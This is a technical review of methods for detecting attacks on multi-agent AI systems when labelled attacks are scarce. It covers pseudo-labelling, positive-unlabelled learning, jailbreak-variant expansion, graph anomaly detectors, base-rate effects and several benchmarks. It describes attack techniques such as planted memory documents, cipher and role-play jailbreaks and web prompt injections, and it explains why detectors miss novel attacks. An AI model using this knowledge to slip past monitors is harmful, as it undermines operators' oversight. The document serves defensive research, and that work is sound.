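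Suppose an operator has records of 10,000 agents, of which 100 were under attack. In 60 cases the attacker used a familiar method, telling the agent to argue for a wrong answer. In the other 40 the attacker used a new one, planting a false document in the agent's memory. A detector trained on the familiar method produces these pseudo-labels:

| | Pseudo-label "attack" | Pseudo-label "normal" | Total |
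|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar attacks | 57 | 3 | 60 |
| New attacks | 4 | 36 | 40 |
| Normal agents | 99 | 9,801 | 9,900 |
| Total | 160 | 9,840 | 10,000 |

The pseudo-labels are 98.6% accurate overall, but only 61 of the 160 pseudo-labelled attacks (38%) are real, and only four are new.

Retraining on these labels would reinforce the detector's mistakes. If a detector can't tell some examples apart, its cross-entropy loss is lowest when it gives each an attack probability equal to the share of them labelled "attack". For the new attacks, that share is 4 of 40, or 0.1, and any normal agents that look similar would lower it further. The detector would therefore learn that agents citing planted documents are usually normal. It would also learn to flag the kind of honest agent that caused the 99 false alarms. The marine study calls this confirmation bias and warns that a model's predictions get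 worse as it trains on its own errors.

Pseudo-labelling can sometimes extend the range of attacks a detector recognises. Perhaps it flagged the four new attacks because the agents in those cases also used phrases typical of the familiar ones. Retraining could then lead it to associate the planted documents with attacks, even when the phrases are missing. *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Reasoning under Limited Supervision* (2026) cites theoretical work showing that self-training can turn a weak learner into a strong one under certain assumptions about the data. In this example, however, the 36 missed attacks are labelled harmless, so they train the detector to associate the planted documents with harmless behaviour, and they outnumber the four nine to one.

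Leaving uncertain cases out of the retraining would probably not help much with the 36 missed attacks, because it removes only cases with middling scores. The attacks that detectors missed in Biswas's tests mostly scored close to zero, so they would have entered the training data as confident examples of normal behaviour.

Changing the cut-off for the "attack" label involves a trade-off. The top and bottom rows of this table are invented to show what might happen:

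| Cut-off | Familiar attacks | New attacks | Normal agents | Share of "attack" labels that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher | 50 | 1 | 9 | 85% |
| Original | 57 | 4 | 99 | 38% |
| Lower | 59 | 20 | 990 | 7% |

A higher cut-off helps if false alarms are spoiling the training data and the operator mainly wants more examples of the familiar attack, for instance in new wording. But it removes three of the four examples of the new attack, which hurts an operator who wants to learn about that attack. A lower cut-off finds more new attacks, but normal agents far outnumber them in the results.

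Some studies in *When Labels Are Scarce* (2026), a review of research on finding vulnerabilities in code, accept a pseudo-label only when several classifiers agree. If two detectors had the error rates above and made independent mistakes, they would both flag about 54 familiar attacks, one normal agent and, on average, less than one new attack. Nearly all of these labels would be correct, but they would add almost no information about the new attack method. It would probably be better to give the detectors different evidence and let each supply labels for the other. A detector that reads the agent's memory may easily catch a planted document, even if the agent's messages look ordinary.

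Pseudo-labels for infection are harder to get right, because INFA-Guard's detector has no true labels to check against at run time. If the operator also trained the next detector on the output of the correction step, which can wrongly flag a neighbouring agent, that detector would learn those mistakes too.

Pseudo-labelling has worked for attacks that change gradually. *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) found that a fixed jailbreak detector became outdated, whereas one regularly retrained on its own labels kept up. A wholly new technique would be a harder test. The study also tested active monitoring, which checks whether a prompt makes a model give harmful answers. At a 1% false-positive rate, it caught 95.9% of the jailbreaks that produced harmful output. Active monitoring was less accurate than continual retraining on this dataset, but it does not depend on a new jailbreak resembling an old one.

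### Learning from known incidents

In the example above, pseudo-labelling assumes that any agent the detector doesn't flag is normal. Positive-unlabelled learning instead treats the unlabelled records as a mixture of normal agents and unnoticed attacks. Elkan and Noto (2008), in *Learning Classifiers from Only Positive and Unlabeled Data*, showed how to estimate the probability of an attack from such records.

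Let y be 1 if an agent was under attack, and let s be 1 if the operator knows about it. The operator trains an ordinary classifier to separate the known incidents from all the other records. For an agent with features x, its output g(x) estimates P(s = 1 | x), the probability that the agent is a known incident. To be one, the agent must have been attacked and somebody must have noticed, so

P(s = 1 | x) = P(y = 1 | x) × P(s = 1 | y = 1, x).

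Now assume that known incidents are a random fraction c of all attacks, so every attack has the same chance of being noticed, whatever it looks like. The last term is then c, and

P(y = 1 | x) = g(x)/c.

For example, suppose 500 of 1,000 agents that look alike were under attack. If c is 0.2, the operator knows of 100 of the attacks. A well-trained classifier outputs 0.1 for these agents, and dividing by 0.2 gives the correct probability of attack, 0.5.

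Dividing every output by the same number does not change their order, so it cannot improve the detector's AUC, but it does help with choosing a threshold. With c at 0.2, an accurate classifier's undivided output can never exceed 0.2, so an operator who set the threshold at 0.5 would never receive an alarm. To flag agents that are more likely than not to be under attack, the threshold on that output should be 0.5c, or 0.1.

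Elkan and Noto also give a way to retrain with the unlabelled records. Each one enters the training data twice, as an attack with weight w and as a normal example with weight 1 − w, where

w = [(1 − c)/c] × [g(x)/(1 − g(x))].

In the example, w is 4 × 0.1/0.9, or about 0.44, which is correct because 400 of the 900 unlabelled agents were under attack. Pseudo-labelling would have assigned each of the 900 to one class or the other.

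The operator can estimate c by averaging the classifier's outputs for known incidents kept out of training. In a simulation with 500 positive and 1,000 negative examples, where the true c was 0.2, Elkan and Noto obtained an estimate of 0.193 from just 20 labelled examples. The estimate is less reliable when attacks look like normal work. Suppose half of the known incidents are unmistakable and score 0.2, while the other half resemble honest mistakes and score 0.1. The average is 0.15, and dividing an output of 0.1 by 0.15 gives a probability of 0.67, whereas dividing it by the true c of 0.2 gives 0.5.

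The known incidents also have to come from the same records as the unlabelled cases. If the operator borrows attacks from a public collection or stages them, they can't work out from these data how common attacks are. The classifier can still rank agents, but dividing by c no longer gives a meaningful probability.

#### When only the easy attacks get noticed

The random-fraction assumption is unlikely to hold for security incidents, because attackers try to hide and the incidents an operator knows about tend to be the ones that were easy to notice. Elkan and Noto tested their method on finding protein records missing from a specialised database, and nobody had tried to hide those records.

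Suppose staff noticed 18 of the 60 familiar attacks and two of the 40 new ones. Overall, c is still 20 of 100, or 0.2. If both kinds are distinct from normal behaviour, the classifier's output is 0.3 for a familiar attack and 0.05 for a new one. Dividing by 0.2 gives 1.5, which is impossible as a probability, and 0.25, which is far too low for an agent that is certainly under attack. The operator would also wrongly estimate c as 0.275, the average output over the 20 known incidents, which implies 73 attacks instead of 100.

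If nobody had noticed any of the new attacks, the classifier's output for them would be close to zero, and dividing by c would make little difference.

The operator could correct for this by dividing each output by the chance of noticing that kind of attack, which is 0.3 for familiar attacks and 0.05 for new ones. But the operator can't know that staff notice only 5% of new attacks without knowing how many they miss. *Learning from biased positive-unlabeled data via threshold calibration* criticises existing methods for requiring these chances or making overly restrictive assumptions about how labels arise. It proposes a more general assumption, but some assumption is still necessary. Researchers have started applying this kind of learning to agents, and *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing* (2026) uses it to audit false alarms.

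### Choosing which cases to label

An operator can avoid many of these assumptions by having a person check some of the records. A random sample of 160 of the 10,000 agents would contain between one and two attacks on average, while the 160 flagged by the detector contain 61. Checking all the flagged agents at five minutes each would take about 13 hours, and would remove the 99 false labels and confirm the four new attacks.

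The reviewer would still miss the 36 new attacks that the detector did not flag. Reviewers often choose further cases with scores closest to the threshold, where classification is least certain, but this works badly if the missed attacks score far from the threshold. The reviewer could instead choose cases that several detectors classify differently (committee-based querying) or cases unlike anything in the training data.

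If a separate novelty score picked out 30% of the missed new attacks and 1% of the unflagged normal agents, the reviewer would have to check about 109 more cases, 11 of them new attacks. This would take nine more hours and raise the number of confirmed new attacks from four to 15.

*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) describes a novelty rule of this kind in a guardrail that the security company Sangfor runs in production. Sangfor scores every training conversation for how much it differs from the rest, and sets the cut-off at the 99th percentile of these scores. Conversations from real use that score above the cut-off may concern a harmful topic that was not in the training data. Sangfor recalculates the cut-off after each update, so a topic no longer counts as novel once the guardrail has learned it. About 100 in every 10,000 ordinary conversations should also score above the cut-off,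 few enough for a small team to read. New jailbreak techniques are too varied for Sangfor to detect reliably in this way, so its security staff confirm them.

To label an agent's behaviour, a reviewer needs more than the suspicious message, which may not show whether the agent was malicious or mistaken. The agent's instructions, memory and tool results often show which it was, so an operator who wants useful labels later has to keep these records now. *JailbreaksOverTime* checked 1,200 flagged prompts by hand, but a prompt is much quicker to judge than a long discussion between eight agents.

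Labels chosen this way are good for training but don't reflect how common attacks are, so the operator needs a separate random sample to measure performance.

### Expanding a few observed attacks

Once a reviewer has confirmed a new attack, a language model can write many variations on it. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) tested this idea on jailbreaks before most of the current work on agents. It used six attack strategies, including one that hid harmful requests in a cipher and another that led the conversation towards a forbidden topic over several turns.

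Peng and colleagues gave each defence a few successful examples of every jailbreak strategy. A language model then summarised how an example worked and wrote new jailbreaks in the same style for other harmful requests, making 1,000 attempts per strategy. The most effective defence fine-tuned Llama-Guard-2, a model that checks users' inputs, on these variants and harmless prompts. They adjusted the model's threshold to keep the original refusal rate, so that the defence could not succeed simply by blocking more prompts.

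With one observed example per strategy, this defence reduced the attack success rate by 99.6% on further attacks of the same type and by 93.6% on altered versions that were not in the training data. It therefore learned something broader than the wording of a single attack. For the cipher strategy, the observed examples used a Caesar cipher or character codes, and the altered version used Morse code.

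Training on more variants made the guard much more effective. Across the two kinds of test combined, attacks succeeded 12% of the time when the researchers trained the guard only on copies of the observed examples, and about 1.3% of the time when they used the full set of variants. Using the strongest language model instead of the weakest to write the variants lowered the success rate by about 40%, although the improvement was not steady from one model to the next.

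Regular expressions, which block text that matches a fixed pattern, did nearly as well on attacks of the same type but noticeably worse on the altered versions. An operator who tests an update only against repeats of the original incident could therefore easily choose the wrong defence.

Every altered attack belonged to one of the six known strategies, so these results do not show that a defence can detect attacks that use a new strategy. The attackers also did not adapt to the updated guard, though Peng and colleagues acknowledge that attackers might. The method assumes that someone can identify a successful jailbreak soon after it happens and that the first few successes do limited damage. An agent that sends a customer database to an attacker may do all the damage before anyone has an example to expand.

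Expansion supplies labels for attacks but not for infections, because a developer still has to run the discussions to see which agents each new message persuades.

#### Continual updates

Later work has concentrated on repeating this process as new attacks appear. This might be necessary because existing guardrails can miss many of those attacks. In *AdaptiveGuard* (2025), the guardrail LlamaGuard-8B caught 50% of one type of jailbreak that hides a request in role-play or instructions, 20% of a type that hides it in code, and 12% of a type that encodes it as a string of letters and numbers.

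OpenAI uses a similar process for the agent in its Atlas browser. In December 2025, it described a "rapid response loop" in which an automated attacker searches for new prompt injections. OpenAI then trains the agent against them, prioritising the attacks that currently succeed, according to ITPro. The search supplies new attacks, so OpenAI does not have to wait for an incident. OpenAI also strengthened the safeguards around the agent. Even so, OpenAI wrote that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully" solved (Fortune, 2025).

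Sangfor's guardrail starts from real failures instead. After security staff confirm a failure, they describe it and attach examples. One agent generates training data from this evidence, and another screens that data against the same evidence. The staff label only the original failure, so any misunderstanding in their description could affect both the generated data and the screening.

Two other systems try to reduce human work further:

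- *GuardrailAgent* (2026) searches for newly published jailbreak datasets and papers, for example every week or month, and adds them to its stored knowledge without human labelling. It uses a dataset's popularity as a rough guide to its quality, but a popular dataset can still contain wrong labels, and an attack has to be published before the system can find it.
- *SafeCoEvo* (2026) learns from feedback while an agent is working. It turns recent feedback into written safety rules fairly quickly, and uses accumulated experience to train its guard model over a longer period. A written rule is easier to inspect and remove if the feedback turns out to be wrong.

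### Adapting graph detectors

The methods above use attack labels, but some graph detectors need only a few normal examples from a new system, which are usually easier to obtain. *From Few-Shot to Zero-Shot* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents ARC, a detector trained on four labelled graphs and then used on others without retraining. For each new graph, it receives ten nodes that somebody has marked as normal, tries to reconstruct every other node from them, and treats a large error as a sign of an anomaly.

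A second version, ARCzero, chooses the ten nodes itself. It groups similar nodes, takes some from near the centres of the groups, and scores the rest. It then replaces its ten examples with the lowest-scoring nodes and repeats the process, averaging the scores over all rounds. This is pseudo-labelling applied to normal behaviour. On the seven citation and social-network graphs in the tests, ARC and ARCzero both averaged an AUC of 78.5%, so the ten human labels made no measurable difference.

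This success probably depends on anomalies being rare. They made up between 2% and 22% of the nodes in the test graphs, so a typical node was usually normal. Like BlindGuard, ARCzero would therefore be unreliable once an attack has reached most of the agents, because it could choose agents that repeat the wrong answer as its examples of normal behaviour. An eight-agent system also has too few agents to supply ten normal examples, while the smallest graph in ARC's tests has 1,081 nodes. An operator could take the ten examples from other discussions, but Liu and colleagues did not test this.

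*Correcting False Alarms from Unseen* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) addresses false alarms that occur when normal behaviour changes. For example, a shop that used to sell laptops might add drones, and a detector might flag them as anomalies. The paper's method, TUNE, needs no labels from the new data and leaves the detector unchanged. It learns a correction to the data the detector receives. New kinds of normal node also distort the detector's representation of their neighbours. TUNE estimates this distortion by comparing representations that include information from neighbours with ones that do not, then adjusts the correction to reduce the difference.

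For BWGNN, one of the three detectors tested, TUNE raised the average AUC over eight graphs from 71.6% to 76.9%. A similar correction could help when an operator moves one agent to a new language model and that agent starts to stand out. However, Pan and colleagues introduced new kinds of normal node in their tests, not new kinds of anomaly. A correction that makes unfamiliar data look more familiar might also make a new attack look normal.

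Neither ARC nor TUNE was tested on an AI agent system. ARC's 17 graphs and TUNE's ten come from areas such as social media, online shopping and finance. *Detect by Yourself* (2026) uses agents to design a few-shot graph detector, but the detector does not monitor those agents. The *SAIGuard* experiments ran three older general-purpose graph detectors, DOMINANT, PREM and TAM, on agents' communication graphs, but not ARC or TUNE. This omission is surprising because Yixin Liu worked on ARC, TUNE and *SAIGuard*.

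*GRAD* (2026) comes closer by adapting a graph detector designed for agents. Its graph represents the operations an agent is about to perform and the possible relations between them. As new tasks arrive, GRAD adds small specialist detectors and keeps the earlier ones unchanged, because updating a single shared detector can make it worse at tasks it has already learned. The researchers also test the system separately on attack families held out of training.

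## How can a defence be tested when real attacks are rare?

Testing a defence on attack families held out of training, as in GRAD, still requires labelled attacks. Even a defence trained without attack labels needs them for testing. Real attacks are rare, so most alarms will be false even if the detector is good, and there may be too few attacks to measure how many it misses.

### Why most alarms are false

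Suppose an operator's agents complete a million runs and one run in 10,000 is under attack. A detector with a recall of 95% catches 95 of the 100 attacks. If its false-positive rate is 1%, it also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 normal runs, so its precision is 95/10,094, or 0.9%. An analyst who spends five minutes on each alarm would need about 840 hours to confirm the 95 attacks.

Axelsson (2000) described this problem for software that detects computer intrusions. People tend to ignore how rare something is when they interpret a positive test, a mistake known as the base-rate fallacy. In Axelsson's medical example, a test is 99% accurate and one person in 10,000 has the disease, so a person who tests positive has about a 1% chance of having it.

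The calculation is easier with ratios:

true alarms / false alarms = (recall / false-positive rate) × (attacks / normal runs).

Raising the operator's recall to 100% would add only five true alarms. For half the alarms to be real, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.0095% (95% × 1/9,999), or one false alarm in roughly 10,500 normal runs.

*PIDS-Bench* (2026), a test of prompt-injection detectors, reports the precision of two fine-tuned detectors at different attack rates. With its threshold unchanged, the better one has a precision of 89% when one input in ten is an injection, 43% at one in 100 and 7% at one in 1,000. Its recall is therefore about 75 times its false-positive rate, so at one injection in 10,000 its precision would be about 0.7%.

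A test with many attacks can make a defence's precision look far better than it would be in use. For the persona-based defence, Ma and colleagues measured a recall of up to 100% and a false-positive rate of up to 7.1%. At those upper limits, precision would be 97% if 70% of agents were infected, 86% if 30% were and 12% if 1% were.

False alarms also add up within a run. If an agent reads 20 normal tool outputs and each has an independent 1% chance of raising an alarm, about 18% of normal runs will contain at least one false alarm. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026), a re-evaluation of prompt-injection detectors, reports both the rate per output and the share of tasks with at least one flagged output. An operator whose defence stops the whole run at the first alarm needs the per-task figure.

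### What an operator can learn from normal traffic

An operator can estimate the false-positive rate from unlabelled runs if attacks are rare, because

alarm rate = recall × attack share + false-positive rate × (1 − attack share).

If 0.01% of runs are under attack, real attacks can add at most 0.01 percentage points to the alarm rate. A detector that flags 1.01% of runs must then have a false-positive rate between about 1.00% and 1.01%. The operator needs some reason to believe that attacks are rare, because if 2% of runs could be under attack, all of those alarms might be real.

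The same equation is almost useless for estimating recall. In the example with a million runs, a detector that caught none of the 100 attacks would raise about 9,999 alarms, and one that caught them all would raise about 10,099. The number of false alarms typically varies by about 100 by chance, so the operator could not tell the two detectors apart.

Checking alarms by hand gives the precision and the number of attacks caught, but not the number missed. The five missed attacks in the example are among about 990,000 unflagged runs, or roughly one in 198,000. At five minutes per run, a reviewer who checked unflagged runs at random would need about 16,500 hours to find each one. Developers therefore usually measure recall on staged attacks, and the result applies to those attacks.

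### How many attacks a claim needs

If a detector catches all n independent attacks in a test, we can say with 95% confidence that its miss rate is below about 3/n. This is because a detector with miss rate m has a (1 − m)^n chance of catching all n, and that chance falls to 5% when m is about 3/n. A perfect score on 30 attacks therefore gives an upper limit of about 10%, and a perfect score on 300 gives about 1%. A single miss among 30 raises the limit from 10% to about 15%.

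At one attack in 10,000 runs, an operator would need about three million runs to collect 300 real attacks, and somebody would have to identify them all, including those the detector missed. Staging 300 attacks takes much less work. But the 3/n rule assumes that the attacks are independent examples of the kind the claim covers. 300 versions of the same injection are not independent, because a detector that doesn't recognise the technique will probably miss nearly all of them.

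Counting techniques is often more honest than counting attacks. A detector that catches ten variants of each of 30 techniques has caught 300 attacks, but this result mainly supports the claim that fewer than 10% of similar techniques would get through. Even that claim assumes the 30 techniques are typical of those attackers will use, which is doubtful because detectors' results differ so much between datasets.

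### What AUC and fixed flags leave out

AUC takes every possible threshold into account, including many that no operator could use. Consider two detectors with an AUC of 90%:

- Detector A scores 90% of attacks above every normal run and the other 10% below every normal run.
- Detector B scores every attack above 90% of normal runs and below the other 10%.

In the example with a million runs, Detector A can catch 90 attacks with no false alarms, while Detector B catches none until its operator accepts about 100,000 false alarms.

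*Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) distinguishes how well a detector ranks attacks above normal prompts from how well it decides what to block when false alarms have to stay below a limit. A detector with acceptable overall scores may still block too many legitimate prompts.

*Passing the Test You Trained On* reports AUC and recall at a false-positive rate of 1%. The researchers set the threshold on the same normal examples they use to evaluate the detector. They acknowledge that this favours the detectors, because an operator has to choose a threshold in advance. One of their test sets contains 585 normal tool outputs, so a 1% threshold depends on the five or six that score highest and could change noticeably with a different sample of the same size. Testing much lower rates requires far more normal data, which is easier to collect than attack data. By the 3/n rule,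 an operator would need about 30,000 normal outputs without a single false alarm to support a rate below 0.01%.

Flagging a fixed number of agents avoids having to choose a threshold, but it can hide more false positives during testing. Suppose a defence flags three of the eight agents in every discussion, and every test discussion contains three attackers. A perfect detector would score 100% for precision and recall in this test. But if only one in 10,000 real discussions contains three attackers, the same rule would produce 30,000 flags across those discussions, and only three would be correct. In a discussion without attackers, the false-positive rate is 37.5% however good the detector is.

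A fairer test would set the threshold on one collection of normal discussions, then apply it unchanged to new discussions with no attackers, one attacker or several.

### How often do agents meet attacks?

These calculations need an attack rate, but published measurements tend to count something else. Google searched for prompt injections in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and left social media for a separate study. According to SecurityWeek, Google looked for known injection patterns, then used its Gemini model and human reviewers to remove false positives. The remaining texts included some malicious attacks, but also pranks, attempts to keep AI agents away from a site, search-engine optimisation and helpful guidance.

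Google's early searches produced an overwhelming number of false positives, many of them from research papers, educational blog posts and security articles about prompt injection. Such texts may be mistaken for attacks because they use the same words. In *PIDS-Bench*, the terms that a word-based detector counts most strongly as signs of an attack include "disregard", "system" and "instructions", which also appear in articles explaining how injections work.

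*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, 2026) also studied prompt injection on the web, including its techniques and aims. It concludes that the web already contains text intended to interfere with language models, and that this text is a growing source of tension between websites and the automated systems that read them.

Neither kind of count gives the share of agent runs that are attacked. An agent that visits only a few trusted sites may never read an injected page, while one that reads email may receive attacks that no web archive contains. A search for known patterns also misses new ones. Some of the texts Google found, such as a request for AI agents to stay away, do not threaten the user.

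An operator is safer calculating precision over a range of attack rates. For the detector with 95% recall and a 1% false-positive rate, precision is about 9% when one run in 1,000 is an attack and 0.1% when one in 100,000 is.

### MAADBench: tasks with a known answer at every step

Researchers can avoid some of the labelling problem by creating tasks together with their answers. In *MAADBench*, Ma, Hofmann and colleagues (2026) had agents solve text-based escape rooms. In each puzzle, one agent picks out the real clue from fake ones, and another solves the mathematics or programming problem it contains. The agents then find the right instrument, such as a thermometer, and add the answer to its reading, converting units if necessary. In rooms with several puzzles that depend on each other, a planning agent chooses the order.

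The program that generates a room has the correct output of every step. If the right answer to a clue is 15 and the agent gives 12, the program labels that step as an anomaly, so no human or language model has to judge it.

Ma, Hofmann and colleagues ran 200 rooms with five language models and varying settings, producing 5,200 records for about $394. Labelling them cost essentially nothing. They estimate that TRAIL, an older benchmark in which one person annotated each record and four others checked it, cost about $38 per record. At that price, labelling 5,200 records would cost almost $200,000. Researchers can also regenerate the data when new models appear. This is useful because models fail at different steps, and one detector's AUC varied by nearly 38 points depending on which model ran the agents.

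The researchers tested 25 detectors on data from 17,180 steps, about 20% of which were wrong. The table shows some of the results as percentages. The last column is the average of the AUCs for the seven types of step.

| Detector | Labels used in training | AUC, all steps together | Average AUC within a type of step |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost (an ensemble of decision trees) | Normal and wrong steps | 87.8 | 78 |
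| G-Safeguard | Normal and wrong steps | 83.4 | 71 |
| G-Safeguard | Only 5% labelled anomalies | 79.7 | 67 |
| DOMINANT | Normal steps only | 70.2 | 45 |
| Gemma-4-31B, prompted as a judge | None | 59.4 | 64 |
| BlindGuard | Normal steps only | 41.5 | 47 |

Labels help in these tests, and a small number gives most of the benefit. G-Safeguard's AUC fell by less than four points when it was trained with only 5% labelled anomalies.

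The last column shows that part of the overall performance comes from recognising which types of step are difficult. Agents got the final update of an instrument wrong 43% of the time, but misjudged whether a puzzle was solved only 0.5% of the time. A detector can therefore rank errors fairly well by giving every final update a high score, without noticing anything wrong in any particular one. DOMINANT's AUC of 70% seems to come from such differences, because within a single type of step it does no better than guessing.

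The supervised detectors may also have an advantage because Ma, Hofmann and colleagues split the data at random by step, so steps from the same run can appear in both training and testing. Some detectors also receive an embedding of everything the agents have written up to that step. These detectors could partly learn to recognise specific runs that went wrong, which would not help with a new run. Keeping whole rooms out of training would make the test stricter.

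BlindGuard did worse than guessing, but this may reflect the set-up more than the method. BlindGuard compares agents with one another, but the agents in this benchmark have different jobs. The benchmark also represents each agent by its standing instructions and puts what agents write on the channels between them. G-Safeguard uses those channels, whereas BlindGuard as published relies on the agents' own embeddings, so BlindGuard may have had little information about whether a step was right.

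Even the better detectors tend to miss early errors. In puzzles with several wrong steps, the fully supervised G-Safeguard caught 17% of the first errors, 64% of the middle ones and 68% of the last. This is a problem for a run-time defence, which ought to act before the first error spreads.

The researchers generally turned scores into flags by flagging as many steps as there were anomalies in the test set, a number an operator would not know. With this advantage, XGBoost found about 59% of the wrong steps, and about 41% of its flags were false.

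### CatchBench: testing the labels as well

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CatchBench*, combined records from existing collections with agent configurations they had gathered. They documented how each group of examples received its labels. The benchmark covers checks before a run, when only the agent's configuration is available, during the run, and after it. The main results in per cent are:

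| Question | Data | Source of the labels | Trivial method | Best method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does an agent have permissions it doesn't need? | 1,187 configurations | Language models, recorded use or planted permissions, depending on the source | F1 60 | F1 70 |
| Will a software-repair run fail? | 376 runs, seen in part | Outcome of the task | AUC 48 | AUC 82 |
| Did the software-repair run fail? | The same runs, complete | Outcome of the task | AUC 48 | AUC 85 |
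| Will a customer-service run fail? | 660 runs, seen in part | Outcome of the task | AUC 50 | AUC 65 |
| Did the customer-service run fail? | The same runs, complete | Outcome of the task | AUC 50 | AUC 67 |
| Which step caused the failure? | 126 failed runs | Human reviewers | 12 right | 45 right |

The scores for partial runs are averages of four measurements, taken after 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of each run. An operator could not reproduce the first three exactly, because a run's total length is unknown until it ends.

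The best score for complete software-repair runs, 85%, came from a single training run of an unstable detector. An adapted version of G-Safeguard averaged 82.4% over five training runs, which is not clearly better than the 81.9% average of a simpler model using hand-built features. An adapted GUARDIAN reached 76.7%. ECOD, a general-purpose unsupervised detector, reached 76.5% using only simple measures such as the size of the repair run and counts of events.

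Current language models still have difficulty finding the step that caused a failure. GPT-5.5 chose the right step in 45% of cases, and the newer GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 did so in 45% to 50% of cases in repeated tests.

#### Shortcuts in the data

Zhao and colleagues' most useful results concern the benchmark itself. Some of its configurations come from InjecAgent, the collection behind G-Safeguard's tool attacks. These configurations always list the tool the user needs first and the attacker's tools after it. A rule that flags every tool except the first found all 510 unnecessary permissions with no false alarms. The rule doesn't use the tools' names or functions, so a high score on these configurations is no evidence that a detector can work out which permissions a task needs.

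Run length was another shortcut, because failed runs in the software-repair data tend to be shorter. After a simple adjustment for length, adding information about how steps depend on each other appeared to raise AUC by 14.7 points. With an adjustment that allowed a curved relationship, the change was −0.5 points and statistically indistinguishable from zero, so the dependency information had apparently been a proxy for length. In the customer-service data, where length matters little, the gain was about 4.5 points with either adjustment.

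Zhao and colleagues also planted faults in real runs, but set five conditions for treating the results as evidence. Each fault must match a documented type of failure, no trivial check may find it, and faulty and clean runs must look alike statistically. The labels must not depend on any detector, and people must confirm that the fault is real. A simple check for traces of the editing found every fault in one set. A second set avoided those traces, but three of the conditions remained undecided and nobody had yet confirmed its faults by hand. The researchers therefore excluded both sets from their evidence.

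A developer who stages attacks could apply the same conditions. They can quickly check whether message length, an agent's position in the list or a repeated phrase alone identifies the attackers. If so, high recall on those attacks is little evidence that the defence would detect real ones.

### Telling attacks from ordinary failures

Neither *MAADBench* nor *CatchBench* tests whether a detector can separate attacks from ordinary failures. The anomalies in *MAADBench* are honest mistakes, and *CatchBench* labels failed runs, planted faults and unnecessary permissions. Both studies trained their versions of G-Safeguard on ordinary failures, so the results show that its design can learn to recognise mistakes, but not whether a version trained on attacks would also flag honest mistakes.

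A detector's false-positive rate on ordinary failures could matter more than its rate on successful runs, because failures are common. Suppose that out of 10,000 runs, 10 are under attack, 2,000 fail for ordinary reasons and 7,990 succeed. A detector flags 90% of the attacked runs, 60% of the ordinary failures and 1% of the successful runs. It raises nine true alarms and about 1,280 false ones, 1,200 of them on ordinary failures, so its precision is 0.7%. On a test with equal numbers of attacked and successful runs, and no ordinary failures, its precision would be 99%.

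Developers could test whether a detector distinguishes attacks from honest mistakes by adding attackers to tasks like those in *MAADBench*. The generator would still label the wrong steps, and the experimenter would know which agents are attackers. Developers could then report separate false-positive rates for correct steps and honest mistakes. They could also calculate an AUC using only attacks and honest mistakes, on which a detector that responds only to errors would score close to 50%.

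### Combining human and machine labels

An operator with many alarms and little time can have a language model label all of them and a person check some. Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, combines the two sets of labels without assuming that the model is accurate. To estimate a share, it uses

estimate = average machine label + average of (human label − machine label).

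The first average covers the large set that only the machine has labelled, and the second covers the smaller set that a person has also checked. Labels are 1 for an attack and 0 for anything else.

For example, suppose a language model labels 10,000 alarms and marks 5.5% of them as attacks. A person then checks a separate random sample of 400 alarms, 24 of which the model marked as attacks. The person agrees with 16 of those and finds two attacks that the model marked as harmless. The model therefore marked 6% of the sample as attacks, while the person found 18, or 4.5%, so the model overestimates by 1.5 percentage points. Subtracting this from 5.5% gives a corrected estimate of 4% for the detector's precision.

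The 95% margin of error is about 1.6 points, compared with 2.0 points for the person's labels alone. Without the model, the person would have to check about 640 alarms to reach 1.6 points. The gain depends on how often the model and the person agree, and with a poor model, the large set of machine labels adds almost nothing.

The human-checked alarms must be a random sample from the same population as the others. If the reviewer picks the most suspicious ones, the correction measures the model's errors on suspicious alarms and may be wrong for the rest. The operator can still check suspicious alarms more often if every alarm has a known chance of selection and the calculation weights each checked alarm by one divided by that chance. The human labels must also be correct, and nobody may tune the model on the 400 checked alarms, because its errors on them would then understate its errors elsewhere.

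The method is much less useful for finding missed attacks in all traffic. If one run in 10,000 is under attack, a random sample of 400 runs has a 96% chance of containing no attacks. The person and the model may then agree on every run, which makes the correction zero and the calculated margin of error very small. But by the 3/n rule, 400 agreements only support the claim that the model is wrong on fewer than about 0.75% of runs. That limit is 75 times the share of runs under attack, so the model could be missing every attack.

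## What can be deployed where labels are scarce?

The remedy for scarce labels depends on why they are scarce. A hospital may have no examples of attacks written in medical language, and a company that arranges its agents in an unusual way may have no examples of attacks on such a system. Both can stage attacks and label them. Staging helps much less when nobody can say what an agent should have answered, or whether it meant to mislead, because the experimenter doesn't know how to label the results.

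### Specialised vocabulary

*PIDS-Bench* tests prompt-injection detectors on text from medicine, law, finance and code, with 250 harmless texts and 250 injections from each field. The harmless texts come from existing collections, including European Court of Human Rights cases and a set of medical questions and answers. GPT-4o-mini wrote the injections in each field's vocabulary, so half of the test is synthetic.

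The table shows results, in per cent, for two detectors trained on the benchmark's general data. One is DistilBERT, a small language model, whose figures are averages over five training runs. The other only weighs words and pairs of words.

| Field | DistilBERT: injections caught | DistilBERT: false alarms | Word-based: injections caught | Word-based: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 99.9 | 0.2 | 98.8 | 0.0 |
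| Law | 99.2 | 25.4 | 96.8 | 25.2 |
| Finance | 100.0 | 1.0 | 99.6 | 1.2 |
| Code | 43.5 | 2.9 | 91.6 | 0.4 |

DistilBERT missed more than half of the injections in code. In law, it caught nearly all injections but wrongly flagged a quarter of the harmless texts. The false-alarm rate had a standard deviation of 20 percentage points between training runs, so a law firm that trained the detector once could have ended up with few false alarms or a great many.

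The excellent medical results probably overstate the detectors' accuracy. Attacks written by a language model seem easier to recognise. On the benchmark's general test, the word-based detector had an F1 score of 99.6% on examples that GPT-4o-mini generated from templates and 94.7% on the rest. Public medical questions and answers also have little in common with clinical notes, in which staff give each other instructions such as "ignore the earlier dose". In a separate set of harmless prompts about security and AI, the benchmark's best detector flagged 59% of those phrased like instructions as attacks, compared with 25% of the others.

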